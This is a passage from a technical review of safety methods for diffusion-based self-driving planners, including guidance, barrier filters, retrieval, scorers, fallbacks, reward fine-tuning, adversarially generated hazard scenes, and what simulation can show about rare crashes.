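MAD pushes a predicted pedestrian towards the car to find out which plans would fail. The same technique, called guidance, can push the ego vehicle's own trajectory away from a collision while the model is generating it. A filter corrects or rejects a trajectory after the model has generated it. In principle, either could produce the emergency stop that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

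### How guidance works

Guidance needs an energy E, a formula that gives each trajectory a penalty. A trajectory that hits someone might have an energy of 10, and a safe one an energy of 0. If q(x₀) is the probability density that the model gives to a trajectory x₀ in the current scene, the guided planner should sample from

p(x₀) ∝ q(x₀) · exp(−E(x₀))

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Human-like trajectories stay likely, and penalised ones become rarer.

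In theory, guidance is far more efficient than drawing more samples. Take a planner that stops for a pedestrian in 0.04 percent of its draws, the rough estimate for ReCogDrive, and hits the pedestrian in all the others. If guidance assigns the collision an energy of 5, stops make up 6 percent of the guided samples. With an energy of 10, they make up 90 percent. But if the model gives a stop zero probability, exact guidance will never produce one.

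The energy applies to finished trajectories, which don't exist yet during denoising. Zheng and colleagues therefore apply it to the network's current estimate μ of the clean trajectories, and subtract its gradient from the score at every denoising step:

guided score(xₜ) = score(xₜ) − ∇E(μ(xₜ, t, C))

The gradient points in the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the trajectory towards a lower penalty. Engineers can add or remove penalty terms without retraining the network.

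The collision energy in Diffusion Planner depends on D, the gap between the ego vehicle and a predicted neighbour at one moment, which is negative when the two overlap. Each neighbour at each moment contributes

penalty = (1/ω) · (eᶻ − z), with z = ω · max(1 − D/r, 0)

The penalty is constant beyond the distance r, so it doesn't push the sample there. Within r, the push starts at zero and grows steeply as the gap closes, at a rate set by ω. The energy averages near misses and overlaps separately, so many near misses can't dilute the penalty for a brief collision.

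In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a vehicle approaches the ego vehicle from behind. With the collision energy alone, the ego vehicle leaves the road to avoid it. When they add a second energy that penalises how far the ego vehicle strays beyond the lane, it stays on the road and still avoids the other vehicle. They demonstrate guidance only on individual scenes and give no collision rates for it.

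### Why guidance offers no guarantee

The gradient in the formula is an approximation. Exact guidance would use the energy

Eₜ(xₜ) = −log( average of exp(−E(x₀)) )

where the average runs over every clean trajectory x₀ that could lie behind the noisy one. The network supplies only the average trajectory, and the energy of an average can be misleading. In the pedestrian example, the early estimate lies halfway between braking and steering and runs into the pedestrian. The formula adds a strong push, although both finished plans would be safe and exact guidance would add none. The opposite error is more dangerous. If one likely plan hits a parked car on the left and another hits a parked car on the right, their average passes between the two and gets no push at all.

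Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* that this approximation is typically reliable only near the end of denoising, when the trajectory has largely settled on one plan. They propose finishing a trajectory first, moving it towards lower energy while keeping it close to the original, and then adding noise again for the next round. So far they have shown this only for holding a target speed, and they leave collision avoidance to future work.

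Errors in the planner's predictions of other road users also affect guidance. The collision energy uses the neighbours' trajectories from the same sample, so if the model wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, the energy does not penalise a plan that would hit them. As written, the formula could let guidance reduce the penalty by moving a neighbour's predicted trajectory out of the way, unless the code blocks that part of the gradient.

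Energies can also conflict. If the only free space is an empty pavement, the collision energy pushes the trajectory towards it and the lane energy pushes it back. The two can cancel out, leaving a trajectory that still hits the pedestrian. The outcome depends on their relative strength, which engineers have to set before they know what emergency the car will face.

Guidance can still work well when the energy is simple and the hazard's position is certain, as when Cercola and colleagues gave the sampler the obstacle's exact position.

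### Guiding another car into the planner's way

Pal and colleagues also used guidance to attack planners. In each scene they picked a car already driving near the ego vehicle and steered it with energies that made it cut in front and brake. They used twenty denoising steps instead of ten and placed more of them at low noise, where the approximate gradient works better.

Pal and colleagues compared Diffusion Planner with their own version, which has a different decoder, the part of the network that relates the trajectories to the scene. Neither planner used guidance for its own driving. When both were trained on 250,000 scenes, their version scored higher in all six nuPlan tests. With a million scenes, it won three tests by less than half a point each and lost the other three by about three points each. They call this no clear winner. The attack used 25 scenes from one of these test sets.

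| On the 25 scenes | Diffusion Planner | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the attack | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| Score with the attack | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| At-fault collisions without the attack | 4% | 4% |
| At-fault collisions with the attack | 23% | 26% |
| Time-to-collision result without the attack | 91% | 96% |
| Time-to-collision result with the attack | 87% | 70% |

The new version started four points ahead and ended thirteen behind. This is a warning against choosing a planner by its benchmark score, but it is weak evidence of which of the two crashes more, because the difference in at-fault collisions is less than one scene in 25. Pal and colleagues selected the scenes by hand, using rules they had set beforehand, and concede that they can't fully exclude selection bias.

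Both planners only braked in response to the attacking car and did not try to steer around it. They struggled at intersections, where braking could not resolve the conflict. Zheng and colleagues had already written that Diffusion Planner is weak at large sideways movements because its training data contain few lane changes or avoidance manoeuvres.

An attack of this kind can work with imperfect guidance, because the tester loses only a little time when the steered car fails to cause trouble. But a planner that relies on guidance for its own safety needs that guidance to work in every emergency.

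### Control barrier filters

A control barrier function replaces the penalty with a condition that the car must satisfy at every moment. It defines a number h that is positive when the car is safe, for example the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a safety margin. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. In the simplest case, α(h) = k · h, so h may shrink quickly while it is large but ever more slowly as it nears zero. A car that always satisfies the condition never crosses into h < 0.

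Suppose k is 0.6 per second, the margin is 2 metres, and a stationary car stands 20 metres ahead. Then h is 18 metres and the ego vehicle may approach at up to 10.8 metres per second, so if it is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it needs no correction yet. When h has fallen to 5 metres, it may approach at no more than 3 metres per second.

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, build such a filter into the denoising of Diffusion Planner. They represent each vehicle as a line along its length and measure the distance between the lines, which wastes less space than a circle around each vehicle. At each denoising step, the filter

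1. takes the network's current estimate of the clean trajectory and flags the neighbours that come too close to it,
2. converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration that a real car could carry out,
3. keeps the steering and changes the speed as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition for the flagged neighbours, and
4. adds noise to the corrected trajectory and passes it to the next denoising step.

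PC-Diffuser's filter can slow the car down but never makes it swerve. Ku and Lyu chose this because a filter that also changes the steering can push the car into another lane. In one left turn against oncoming traffic, a method that could change the path avoided a collision by driving into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited and then turned.

They prove that a speed satisfying the condition always exists, because stopping always satisfies it. But the proof assumes the car can change speed instantly. If an obstacle appears 10 metres ahead in the example above, the car has to slow from 10 to 4.8 metres per second within one 0.1-second step, which requires more than six times the braking that tyres allow. The formula for dh/dt also includes only the ego vehicle's motion, so a stopped car satisfies the condition even while another vehicle is driving into it. In practice, the filter includes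 slack variables that let it violate the condition when it can't satisfy it.

The filter is also slow. When it corrects the plan at every denoising step, PC-Diffuser produces two plans per second, a fifth of the base planner's rate. Each plan takes half a second, longer than the 0.38 seconds that a car at 36 km/h has to react when a pedestrian steps out one second ahead. Correcting once, at the end, takes only 50% longer than running the base planner alone.

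### Choosing scenes by past failure

Ku and Lyu collected all 68 scenes in a nuPlan test set where Diffusion Planner crashed, roughly 7 percent of the set. They then ran several safety methods, all built on the same planner, on these scenes.

| Method | Collision rate | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner alone | 100% | 0.00 |
| Guidance with a collision energy | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| Barrier condition on the denoising steps, three versions | 78.6% to 88.6% | 0.07 to 0.15 |
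| Barrier condition in an optimiser that may change the path | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser, one correction at the end | 16.9% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser, correction at every step | 10.3% | 0.59 |

Testing a change only on scenes where Diffusion Planner failed exaggerates the benefit, because the planner starts from random noise and may pass a scene on a second attempt. If it had an even chance of crashing in each of 136 scenes, it would crash in about 68 on the first run. If the unchanged planner drove those 68 again, it would crash in about 34, so the collision rate on them would fall from 100 to 50 percent.

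A second run of the base planner would measure the effect of luck directly. Without one, the rival methods give a rough estimate. All five are quite different, but they left the collision rate between 74 and 89 percent, so luck probably accounts for no more than about a quarter of the crashes, unless those methods also caused new ones. The fall to 10 percent is much larger than luck would explain. The rivals' percentages fit a set of 70 scenes better than one of 68, so the comparison may not be exact, but the gap is wide enough that this matters little.

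The selection also leaves out any crashes that the filter causes in the other 93 percent of the test set. For the full set, Ku and Lyu report only overall scores, which rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The 68 selected scenes make up 7 percent of the set and rose from 0 to 0.59, which accounts for about 0.04 of the gain. The other scenes therefore scored about the same as before or slightly better on average, so a large number of new crashes is unlikely.

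Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining 10 percent to simulated cars that sometimes converge on the ego vehicle from all sides. The test shows fewer simulated collisions between vehicles, but it does not measure impact speed. A filter that only slows the car cannot prevent a collision with a pedestrian who steps out within the braking distance.

### Starting from what human drivers did

RealDrive looks for safe behaviour in old recordings. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *RealDrive*, compare the current scene with a database of human driving and retrieve the most similar examples. The denoising then blends the retrieved trajectory with the planner's own, using the weight

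λ = sⁿ / (sⁿ + (1 − s)ᵐ)

where s falls from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end, and n and m set the shape of the curve. The retrieved example dominates at first, and the current scene takes over as the noise disappears.

This could help with rare events. In ordinary training, a single emergency stop among ten million recordings has almost no influence, but a search can find it if the network that compares scenes rates it as similar to the current one. If the search instead returns recordings of drivers who carried on past parked cars, they will pull the plan towards carrying on.

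Ding and colleagues report 40 percent fewer collisions on Waymo data in an open-loop test. They drew six four-second trajectories per scene and checked them against recorded traffic. The 40 percent refers to the average collision rate over the six, which fell from 0.43 to 0.26 percent. The rate for the best of the six fell by a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.12 percent, and this is the reduction a car with a perfect scorer would get.

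Retrieving random examples instead of similar ones raised the average collision rate to about 4 percent, roughly nine times the rate of a planner without retrieval. A planner that depends on retrieval therefore needs protection against bad matches, which are most likely in scenes unlike any in the database.

### Ranking candidates by risk

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Drive*, leave the choice to a scorer that examines the surroundings of each candidate. Their planner generates 64 trajectories from starting points on free road that the car could physically reach. It also builds a map of the scene as seen from above, with a risk at each position P:

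R(P) = a · (1 − probability of road at P) + b · probability of an obstacle at P

In training, the scorer learns where collisions and departures from the road occurred. When it assesses a trajectory, it gives extra attention to risky places, so two nearly identical trajectories can get different scores if one passes closer to a pedestrian.

To isolate the scorer's effect, Xie and colleagues trained three versions of it on the same candidate trajectories. On NAVSIM, the subscore for avoiding at-fault collisions was 98.4 with the full scorer, 98.2 without the risk information for each candidate, and 98.0 without the extra attention to risky places and the training for it. The full scorer did better than both reduced versions, but only slightly. In closed-loop tests, the planner successfully completed 94 of the 220 Bench2Drive routes.

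The extra training trajectories may work against emergency braking. Xie and colleagues bend the human's trajectory into a left overtake, a right overtake or an acceleration, but not a harder stop, and keep the results that beat the human's NAVSIM score. Adding these trajectories raised progress but lowered the collision and time-to-collision subscores. The risk-aware scorer made up for the drop. Xie and colleagues name emergency avoidance as a gap, and state that no scorer can recover a manoeuvre missing from the candidates.

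Better candidate trajectories can make the driving worse if the scorer does not improve with them. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) improved a planner's candidates but kept a scorer trained by imitation. In simulations of every candidate, the average score of the best one rose from 90.3 to 91.4, but the score of the one the car drove fell from 89.8 to 89.6. With still better candidates and a scorer trained to predict how each would turn out, the car drove the best available one in 87 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for the imitation scorer.

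### Disagreement as a warning sign

Differences between samples can also indicate uncertainty in the planner's output. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, a planner that draws 128 trajectories at once in about 34 milliseconds. The system calculates the speed each trajectory implies over the next second. If the variance of these speeds exceeds a threshold, the car brakes. Otherwise, it follows one of the trajectories.

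This rule can act on a rare stop that a rule picking the most central sample would discard. Suppose 126 of the 128 samples continue at 10 metres per second and two brake hard, averaging 4 metres per second between 0.5 and 1 second from now. The variance in speed is 0.55, above the threshold of 0.4 that worked best, so the car brakes.

The rule still depends on at least two samples braking. If each sample has a 1.5 percent chance of stopping, a set of 128 contains two or more stops 57 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.04 percent, this happens in about one scene in 800. When all the samples follow nearly the same path into a collision, the variance is close to zero and the rule does not trigger.

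Wintel and colleagues tested the rule in closed loop on two CARLA benchmarks.

| | LAV, no rule | LAV, with rule | Longest6, no rule | Longest6, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Collisions with pedestrians per km | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Driving score | 76.4 | 78.1 | 62.6 | 61.9 |

Both changes in the driving score are well within the four-to-six-point spread between runs. A slightly lower threshold of 0.3 left the vehicle collision rate on Longest6 at 1.11, no better than without the rule. Pedestrian collisions were too rare on both benchmarks to show an effect.

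The variance may be more useful for finding difficult moments. Of the 100 moments with the highest variance in one Longest6 run, 83 involved other road users and seven involved a collision. But the planner missed some dangerous situations, and Wintel and colleagues do not expect a fixed threshold to work in other settings.

### When no sample is safe

The systems differ most in what the car does when every plan is bad.

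| System | Response when no sample is safe |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner with guidance | drives the guided sample anyway |
| PC-Diffuser | relaxes the barrier condition and drives the corrected plan |
| RealDrive | outputs its six plans without a safety check |
| FIRE-Drive | drives the highest-scoring of its 64 candidates |
| EnDfuser | brakes if the samples disagree about speed, and otherwise drives one of them |
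| ExecDiffuser | starts a fixed braking manoeuvre |

Ranking trajectories always puts one first, even if all 64 end in collisions, so a planner also needs an absolute test to detect when all its options are bad. In ExecDiffuser, a plan fails if it leaves the road or comes too close to the predicted path of another road user within three seconds. If all candidates fail, the car instead brakes along its path without changing lanes. This happened at 0.68 percent of the planning moments that Pei and colleagues examined in ordinary nuPlan driving.

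The fallback supplies a stop that the samples lack, but it brakes gently. It aims for a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared and may reach 6, but the deceleration can grow by only 3 metres per second squared each second. From 36 km/h, the car needs about 17 metres to stop even if its deceleration reaches 6, so it stops just short of the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, the car reaches them at about 30 km/h, whereas immediate braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it in just over 6 metres.

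The fallback also has to start in time. Pei and colleagues found that their check detected 87.6 percent of the cases that needed the fallback. It passed unsafe plans at a rate of 2.7 percent overall and 5.1 percent at intersections with a blocked view, where a pedestrian can appear suddenly. The researchers trace these errors to predictions of what other road users will do. If the planner wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, every plan passes the check and the braking never starts.

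A fallback with its own detector would avoid this shared weakness. In the tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, a standard object detector found almost every inserted object, while most planners hardly reacted to them.

Such a brake would have drawbacks. Ku and Lyu warn that emergency braking can be hazardous in dense traffic, where a following driver may not stop in time. A detector alone can't tell whether someone at the kerb will step out, and braking for every pedestrian near the road would stop the car constantly. The brake would therefore have to wait until a pedestrian entered the car's path, leaving less time to stop.

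## Does training on rare or generated hazards help?

Training on hazards changes the network so that a single sampled trajectory is more likely to be safe. Guidance, filters and fallbacks act while the car is driving, without changing the network.

Engineers train planners on rare or generated hazards in two ways. One is to add hazardous scenes to the training data, each with a safe trajectory to imitate, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with their braking trajectories. The other is reinforcement fine-tuning, which scores several of the planner's own samples in a simulator and makes the better ones more likely. Fine-tuning doesn't require a target trajectory, but at least one of the samples has to be good enough to reward.

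### How a reward changes the samples

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) showed how to use rewards to fine-tune diffusion models for robots. *ReCogDrive* (2025) applied the idea to driving, using NAVSIM as the simulator. DiffusionDriveV2, by Zou and colleagues, starts from the trained DiffusionDrive and its 20 anchors.

Reinforcement learning has to know how probable each sample was before it can make the sample more probable. DiffusionDrive normally adds no randomness after the starting noise, so its denoising steps have no probabilities to adjust. During training, Zou and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step. Each step then draws the next, cleaner trajectory from a bell curve centred on the network's output:

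log π(next) = −‖next − centre‖² / (2 · spread²) + constant

Increasing this value moves the centre towards the sampled trajectory. The added noise consists of two random factors that stretch or shrink the whole trajectory lengthwise and sideways, because separate noise at each point would make the path jagged.

For each anchor, the planner draws a group of variants, and NAVSIM gives each one a score r. The advantage A measures how much better a variant did than its group:

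A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

loss = −average of γ · log π(next) · A

The average is over anchors, variants and denoising steps, and the factor γ gives less weight to the early, noisy steps. Training compares variants only with others from the same anchor. If it compared a right turn with going straight, it would favor the more common plan, and the planner would stop generating the turn.

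This would still give a positive advantage to the least bad variant in a group of dangerous ones. To prevent that, Zou and colleagues give every colliding trajectory an advantage of −1 and raise all other negative advantages to zero. They also keep a small imitation term in the loss so that the planner doesn't drift away from ordinary driving.

Suppose a group has four variants in the pedestrian scene. One stops in time and scores 0.4, and three hit the pedestrian and score 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the variant that stops gets an advantage of 1.7. The others get −1. The update moves the denoising steps towards the draws that led to the stop.

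If all four sampled trajectories hit the pedestrian, each gets a reward of −1, and the update moves the network away from all of them. A trajectory slightly to one side of the centre pushes the centre towards the other side. Over many samples these pushes cancel, and none of them moves the network towards stopping.

DiffusionDriveV2 scored 91.2 on NAVSIM, up from 88.1 for DiffusionDrive. About two of those three points came from the progress subscore, which rose from 82.2 to 87.5, and most of the rest came from staying on the drivable area. The subscore for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

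Reward training seems to have made DiffusionDriveV2's samples safer, but the model's new scorer favours faster plans, which nearly cancels the gain in the collision subscore. When Zou and colleagues gave this scorer to the original DiffusionDrive, progress rose to 86.8 but the collision subscore fell to 97.2. Compared with that version, reward training raised the collision subscore by 1.1 points and the time-to-collision subscore from 92.2 to 94.8.

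The 20 sampled trajectories also became more alike, and a measure of their spread fell from 42.3 to 30.3. The score for the ten best rose from 75.3 to 84.4. Much of the lost variety was probably bad driving from the anchors that imitation learning leaves unconstrained.

### When every sample fails

Theodoridis and colleagues found that ReCogDrive's samples almost never include a safe plan in hazard scenes, so reinforcement fine-tuning needs help in the scenes where it matters most. *PlannerRFT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides two kinds of help for Diffusion Planner.

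The first is a reward for failing later. Over a four-second plan, a crash after three seconds earns about three quarters of the credit and a crash after one second earns a quarter, so the planner can rank a group even if every sample crashes. Hitting a stationary obstacle in the lane later means having driven more slowly, so this reward also favours braking, although it doesn't measure impact speed. On a harder nuPlan test set with reactive traffic, the final score was slightly higher with this reward (72.2) than without it (71.6).

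The second is guidance during training, which pushes samples up to 2.5 metres sideways and changes their speed by up to 25 percent, relative to a frozen copy of the planner. A small extra network learns how hard to push in each scene, and the developers remove it before the planner drives. According to the supplement to *PlannerRFT*, recorded driving is mostly straight, so the planner has to be shown sideways movements before a reward can reinforce them.

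The table gives results on the harder test set. Diversity is the overlap measure D that Liao and colleagues used for DiffusionDrive.

| Sampling during fine-tuning | Diversity | Score | Collision subscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 68.2 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary samples | 5.7% | 68.8 | 86.0 |
| Pushes spread evenly up to the limit | 39.8% | 65.8 | 84.4 |
| Pushes from a fixed distribution | 27.7% | 70.7 | 87.7 |
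| Pushes from the learned network | 25.3% | 72.2 | 89.0 |

Ordinary samples differed too little for the reward to distinguish them well, and collisions did not improve. Fine-tuning on the most varied samples did worse than no fine-tuning, because many of the samples were poor and training became unstable. The best version reduced the shortfall in the collision subscore by about a sixth. But its guidance cannot produce an emergency stop by itself, because cutting speed by a quarter only slows a car from 36 km/h to 27 km/h.

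*DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,398 recorded trajectories to find improvements outside a flow-matching planner's own samples. During fine-tuning, the method shifts a generated trajectory slightly towards or away from the nearest recorded ones, checks which shifts delay or prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle or the road edge, and trains the network to move its output that way. On 10,000 scenarios, the share of candidate trajectories that collided fell from 27.2 to 2.9 percent over a short horizon and from 56.5 to 7.2 percent over a longer one. These figures count all candidates before the final selection and ignore moving road users, so they are not crash rates.

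According to *AXE* (2026), a planner that picks from a fixed set of 8,192 recorded trajectories has fewer suitable candidates nearby in rare situations.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues are more sceptical of rewards in *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback*. They fine-tuned diffusion planners for eight driving environments in two software systems, and the closed-loop gains were no larger than the differences between runs with different random seeds. They think safety rewards that are either 0 or 1 have a basic problem. The more exactly such a reward copies the benchmark's collision rule, the less information it gives the network about which way to change, because a slightly better trajectory that still crashes also gets 0.

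### Hazards aimed at one planner

When hazard scenes with a safe target are added to the training data, the planner doesn't have to sample the right manoeuvre first, but someone has to choose which hazards to add. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, based this choice on the planner's own weaknesses in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They worked with DiffusionDrive and with SparseDrive, which picks among parallel candidate plans without diffusion.

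Seyam and colleagues tested DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded street scenes as realistic camera images and adds a vehicle that is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. DiffusionDrive collided in 37.5 percent of the drives and SparseDrive in 28.0 percent. Each planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96 percent of its collisions. Seyam and colleagues therefore retrained only the planning part, not the perception part.

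To find a scene in which the planner fails, they optimise the movements of an attacking vehicle. With the real planner, every attempt would need a new six-camera video, which takes about 1.4 hours of graphics-card time. They instead use a substitute in which a small network takes vehicle positions and lanes instead of images and feeds a frozen copy of the planner's planning part. Producing each hazard then takes four steps.

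1. An optimiser adjusts the attacker's steering and acceleration so that it meets the path the substitute plans, at the same moment, while staying on the road and within realistic limits.
2. The search spreads the attacks over different approach angles and timings, and keeps the one from each recorded scene that comes closest to the ego vehicle.
3. A separate search, without the planner, finds the escape that leaves the most room. It may brake, swerve, hold speed or accelerate. If no escape leaves 4 metres of clearance after a one-second reaction delay, the scene is discarded as unavoidable, which happened to 15 percent of attacks.
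4. A video generator turns the remaining scenes into camera images, and the planner learns to imitate the escape.

The substitute misses nearly half of the collisions that the real DiffusionDrive has on ordinary test data, and the real planner hit the attacker in only 26 of the 50 finished scenes. Scenes where it avoids a collision can still help train it to keep a greater distance.

Each planner trained on a mix of ordinary driving and 50 hazard scenes, with the hazards making up about 14 percent of the samples. Seyam and colleagues gave the alternatives the same number of scenes and the same training. The table shows collision rates averaged over three training runs.

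| Hazard scenes added | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | DiffusionDrive, open-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Ego vehicle strays and recovers, no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% | 0.86% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Attackers not aimed at a planner | 19.1% | 38.8% | 0.63% |
| Attackers aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% | – |
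| Attackers aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% | 1.02% |

The same training data can help one planner and not another. Training against attackers that didn't target a specific planner cut SparseDrive's collisions by a third, but any change in DiffusionDrive's was within the 4.5-point spread between runs. SparseDrive improved with almost any hazards, and kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points of improvement when trained on scenes made for DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points when trained on scenes made for SparseDrive. The study had only two planners, so it is not yet clear whether the difference is related to diffusion.

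Training on unaimed attackers gave DiffusionDrive its lowest open-loop collision rate, 0.63 percent, but its highest closed-loop collision rate. The open-loop test, Challenger, replays attackers that pass close to the recorded car and treats the recorded trajectory as correct, although the recorded driver had no attacker to react to. The unaimed training scenes came from the same generator and had the same kind of target trajectory. A planner can do well on such a test by learning to continue past a threatening vehicle, which prepares it poorly for a vehicle that will hit it.

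Part of the advantage of aimed scenes comes from their better targets. When Seyam and colleagues kept the scripted scenes but replaced their target trajectories with calculated escapes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3 to 30.8 percent. The remaining gap to the 19.2 percent reached with aimed scenes comes from the choice of scenes. Always braking as hard as possible was nearly as good a target, at 33.1 percent, because stopping usually works when there is one attacker and no other traffic.

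The NeuroNCAP score also partly reflects crash severity. A drive without a collision earns 5 points, and a collision earns up to 4, depending on how far the impact speed falls below what it would have been with no reaction. DiffusionDrive's score rose from 3.62 to 4.39 with the training. Combined with the collision rates, these scores imply that the average collision earned about 1.3 points before training and 1.8 after, so the typical impact speed fell from roughly two thirds of the no-reaction speed to just over half. The remaining crashes were therefore somewhat milder as well as fewer, though impact speed is only one factor in injury.

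### Learning the manoeuvre or learning the test

A planner might improve because it has learned to avoid vehicles in general, or because the training hazards resemble those in the test. Resemblance alone does not seem to be enough, since the scripted scenes contain two of NeuroNCAP's three hazard types but hardly helped DiffusionDrive. The attacks aimed at DiffusionDrive were mostly vehicles cutting in, with almost no head-on threats, yet training on them raised its score for oncoming vehicles from 3.2 to 3.9. Training on the scripted scenes, which did include oncoming vehicles, raised it only to 3.3. This suggests that some of what the planner learned from the attacks carries over to other hazards.

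The evidence for SparseDrive is more mixed. Its score for oncoming vehicles reached 4.1 with the scripted scenes and 4.0 with the aimed ones, so in that case matching the hazard type was at least as useful as using aimed scenes.

The training and test images came from different kinds of renderer, so the planners probably did not just learn to spot artificial vehicles. But the training scenes and NeuroNCAP are both built on nuScenes, and the gains could be smaller on another dataset. *SAFER* (2026) shows that such gains can be local. Its planner, which does not use diffusion and continues to learn from its own simulated driving, scored higher in the towns where it practised, but its score did not change in two towns where it had never driven.

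### How much hazard data is too much

In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a second test of generated hazards, varying the share of hazard data. They reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions, insert a vehicle and search for a movement that would make it hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle kept to its recorded path. They keep a scene only if the ego vehicle could still avoid the crash without leaving the road or hitting anyone else. The process takes 112 seconds per scene on one graphics card, less than a tenth of the time two video-based generators need.

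DiffusionDrive and two older planners, UniAD and VAD, were fine-tuned with 0 to 100 percent of the training samples drawn from a dataset containing 549 such hazards. The closed-loop test has ten scenarios, and its score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a planning score for safety and comfort.

| Share of samples from the hazard dataset | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
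| DiffusionDrive, open-loop collisions in hazard scenes | 19.1% | 17.9% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DiffusionDrive, closed-loop score | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| UniAD, closed-loop score | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD, closed-loop score | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |

Open-loop collisions were lowest for all three planners when all the training samples came from the hazard dataset, but closed-loop scores peaked at 25 or 50 percent hazard data. This agrees with Seyam and colleagues that open-loop results are a poor guide. However, the closed-loop scores are weak evidence because each comes from one training run and ten scenarios. A single scenario's score rising from 0 to 0.5 would explain DiffusionDrive's whole improvement. Picking the best of four mixtures after seeing the results also makes the improvement look larger.

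One of the ten scenarios shows the intended effect of the training. A vehicle crosses in front of UniAD, which is not a diffusion planner. The version trained without hazard data detects the vehicle but drives on and collides after 8.5 seconds. The version trained with 50 percent hazard data also detects it, but shortens its plan and gives way.

Training on too many hazards can make ordinary driving worse. When Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Diffusion Planner only on the 10,417 scenes where it had crashed or left the road, its score fell from 82.8 to 77.5 on ordinary nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, and from 69.2 to 63.8 on hard scenes. Fine-tuning on a broader set of 24,691 scenes, which added those where it had only driven poorly, raised the two scores to 84.5 and 72.2. Training it to imitate the human drivers in the broader set lowered both scores, so collecting difficult recordings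 is evidently not enough when the planner only learns to copy the recorded path.

Training with rewards can also make driving worse in ways that a collision count doesn't measure. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), some reward-trained versions of a diffusion planner broke the comfort limits in 79 to 88 percent of scenes, compared with 0.8 percent for the original planner. Another training method, which used the same kind of small add-on to the network, broke them in 0 percent of scenes, so the training method matters.

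Retraining on the aimed hazards of Seyam and colleagues did no such visible harm. On ordinary nuScenes driving, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 0.079 to 0.071 percent, and its distance from the human path hardly changed. SparseDrive's distance from the human path rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.67 metres. But this check is open-loop, so it would not show whether the retrained planners brake for vehicles that pose no threat.

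After the best training, DiffusionDrive still collided in 19.2 percent of the NeuroNCAP drives, and the rate varied by 4.6 points between runs. Oncoming vehicles remained the hardest hazard for both planners. Collision rates depend heavily on which generator produces the hazards. In open-loop tests by Xie, Shi and colleagues, DiffusionDrive without hazard training collided in 5 percent of one generator's scenes and 44 percent of another's, and training on RiskStage's hazards lowered these rates only to 4 and 40 percent. All of the hazards in RiskStage and the aimed scenes are vehicles, and Seyam and colleagues list pedestrians who step into the road as future work.

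## What can simulation prove about rare crashes?

A simulation can show that a planner fails in a particular scene, but the planner's crash rate on the road also depends on how often such scenes occur in real traffic and whether the real car would have failed in them too. Its collision rate on generated hazards is therefore not an estimate of how often it would crash on a road.

### What each kind of simulator leaves out

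*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can hide failures by being gentler than reality, which creates false confidence, or raise false alarms by producing failures that would not happen on a road.

Replayed traffic can both hide real dangers and produce false collisions. Suppose the planner makes an emergency stop for a pedestrian in a scene where the human driver carried on. The replayed car behind does not brake and drives into the ego vehicle. nuPlan does not penalize the planner for this, so the danger of a rear-end crash never affects the score. A replayed pedestrian also never hurries or steps back on seeing the car, so a real pedestrian would have prevented some of the simulated collisions.

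In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other vehicles follow IDM, a simple car-following rule. They keep to the middle of their lane and respond at once to whatever is ahead, so the simulation contains no distracted drivers. In practice, this mode may differ little from replaying recorded vehicles. *NAVSIM* compared its score with closed-loop driving and found that replacing replayed vehicles with IDM vehicles had little effect on how well the two agreed.

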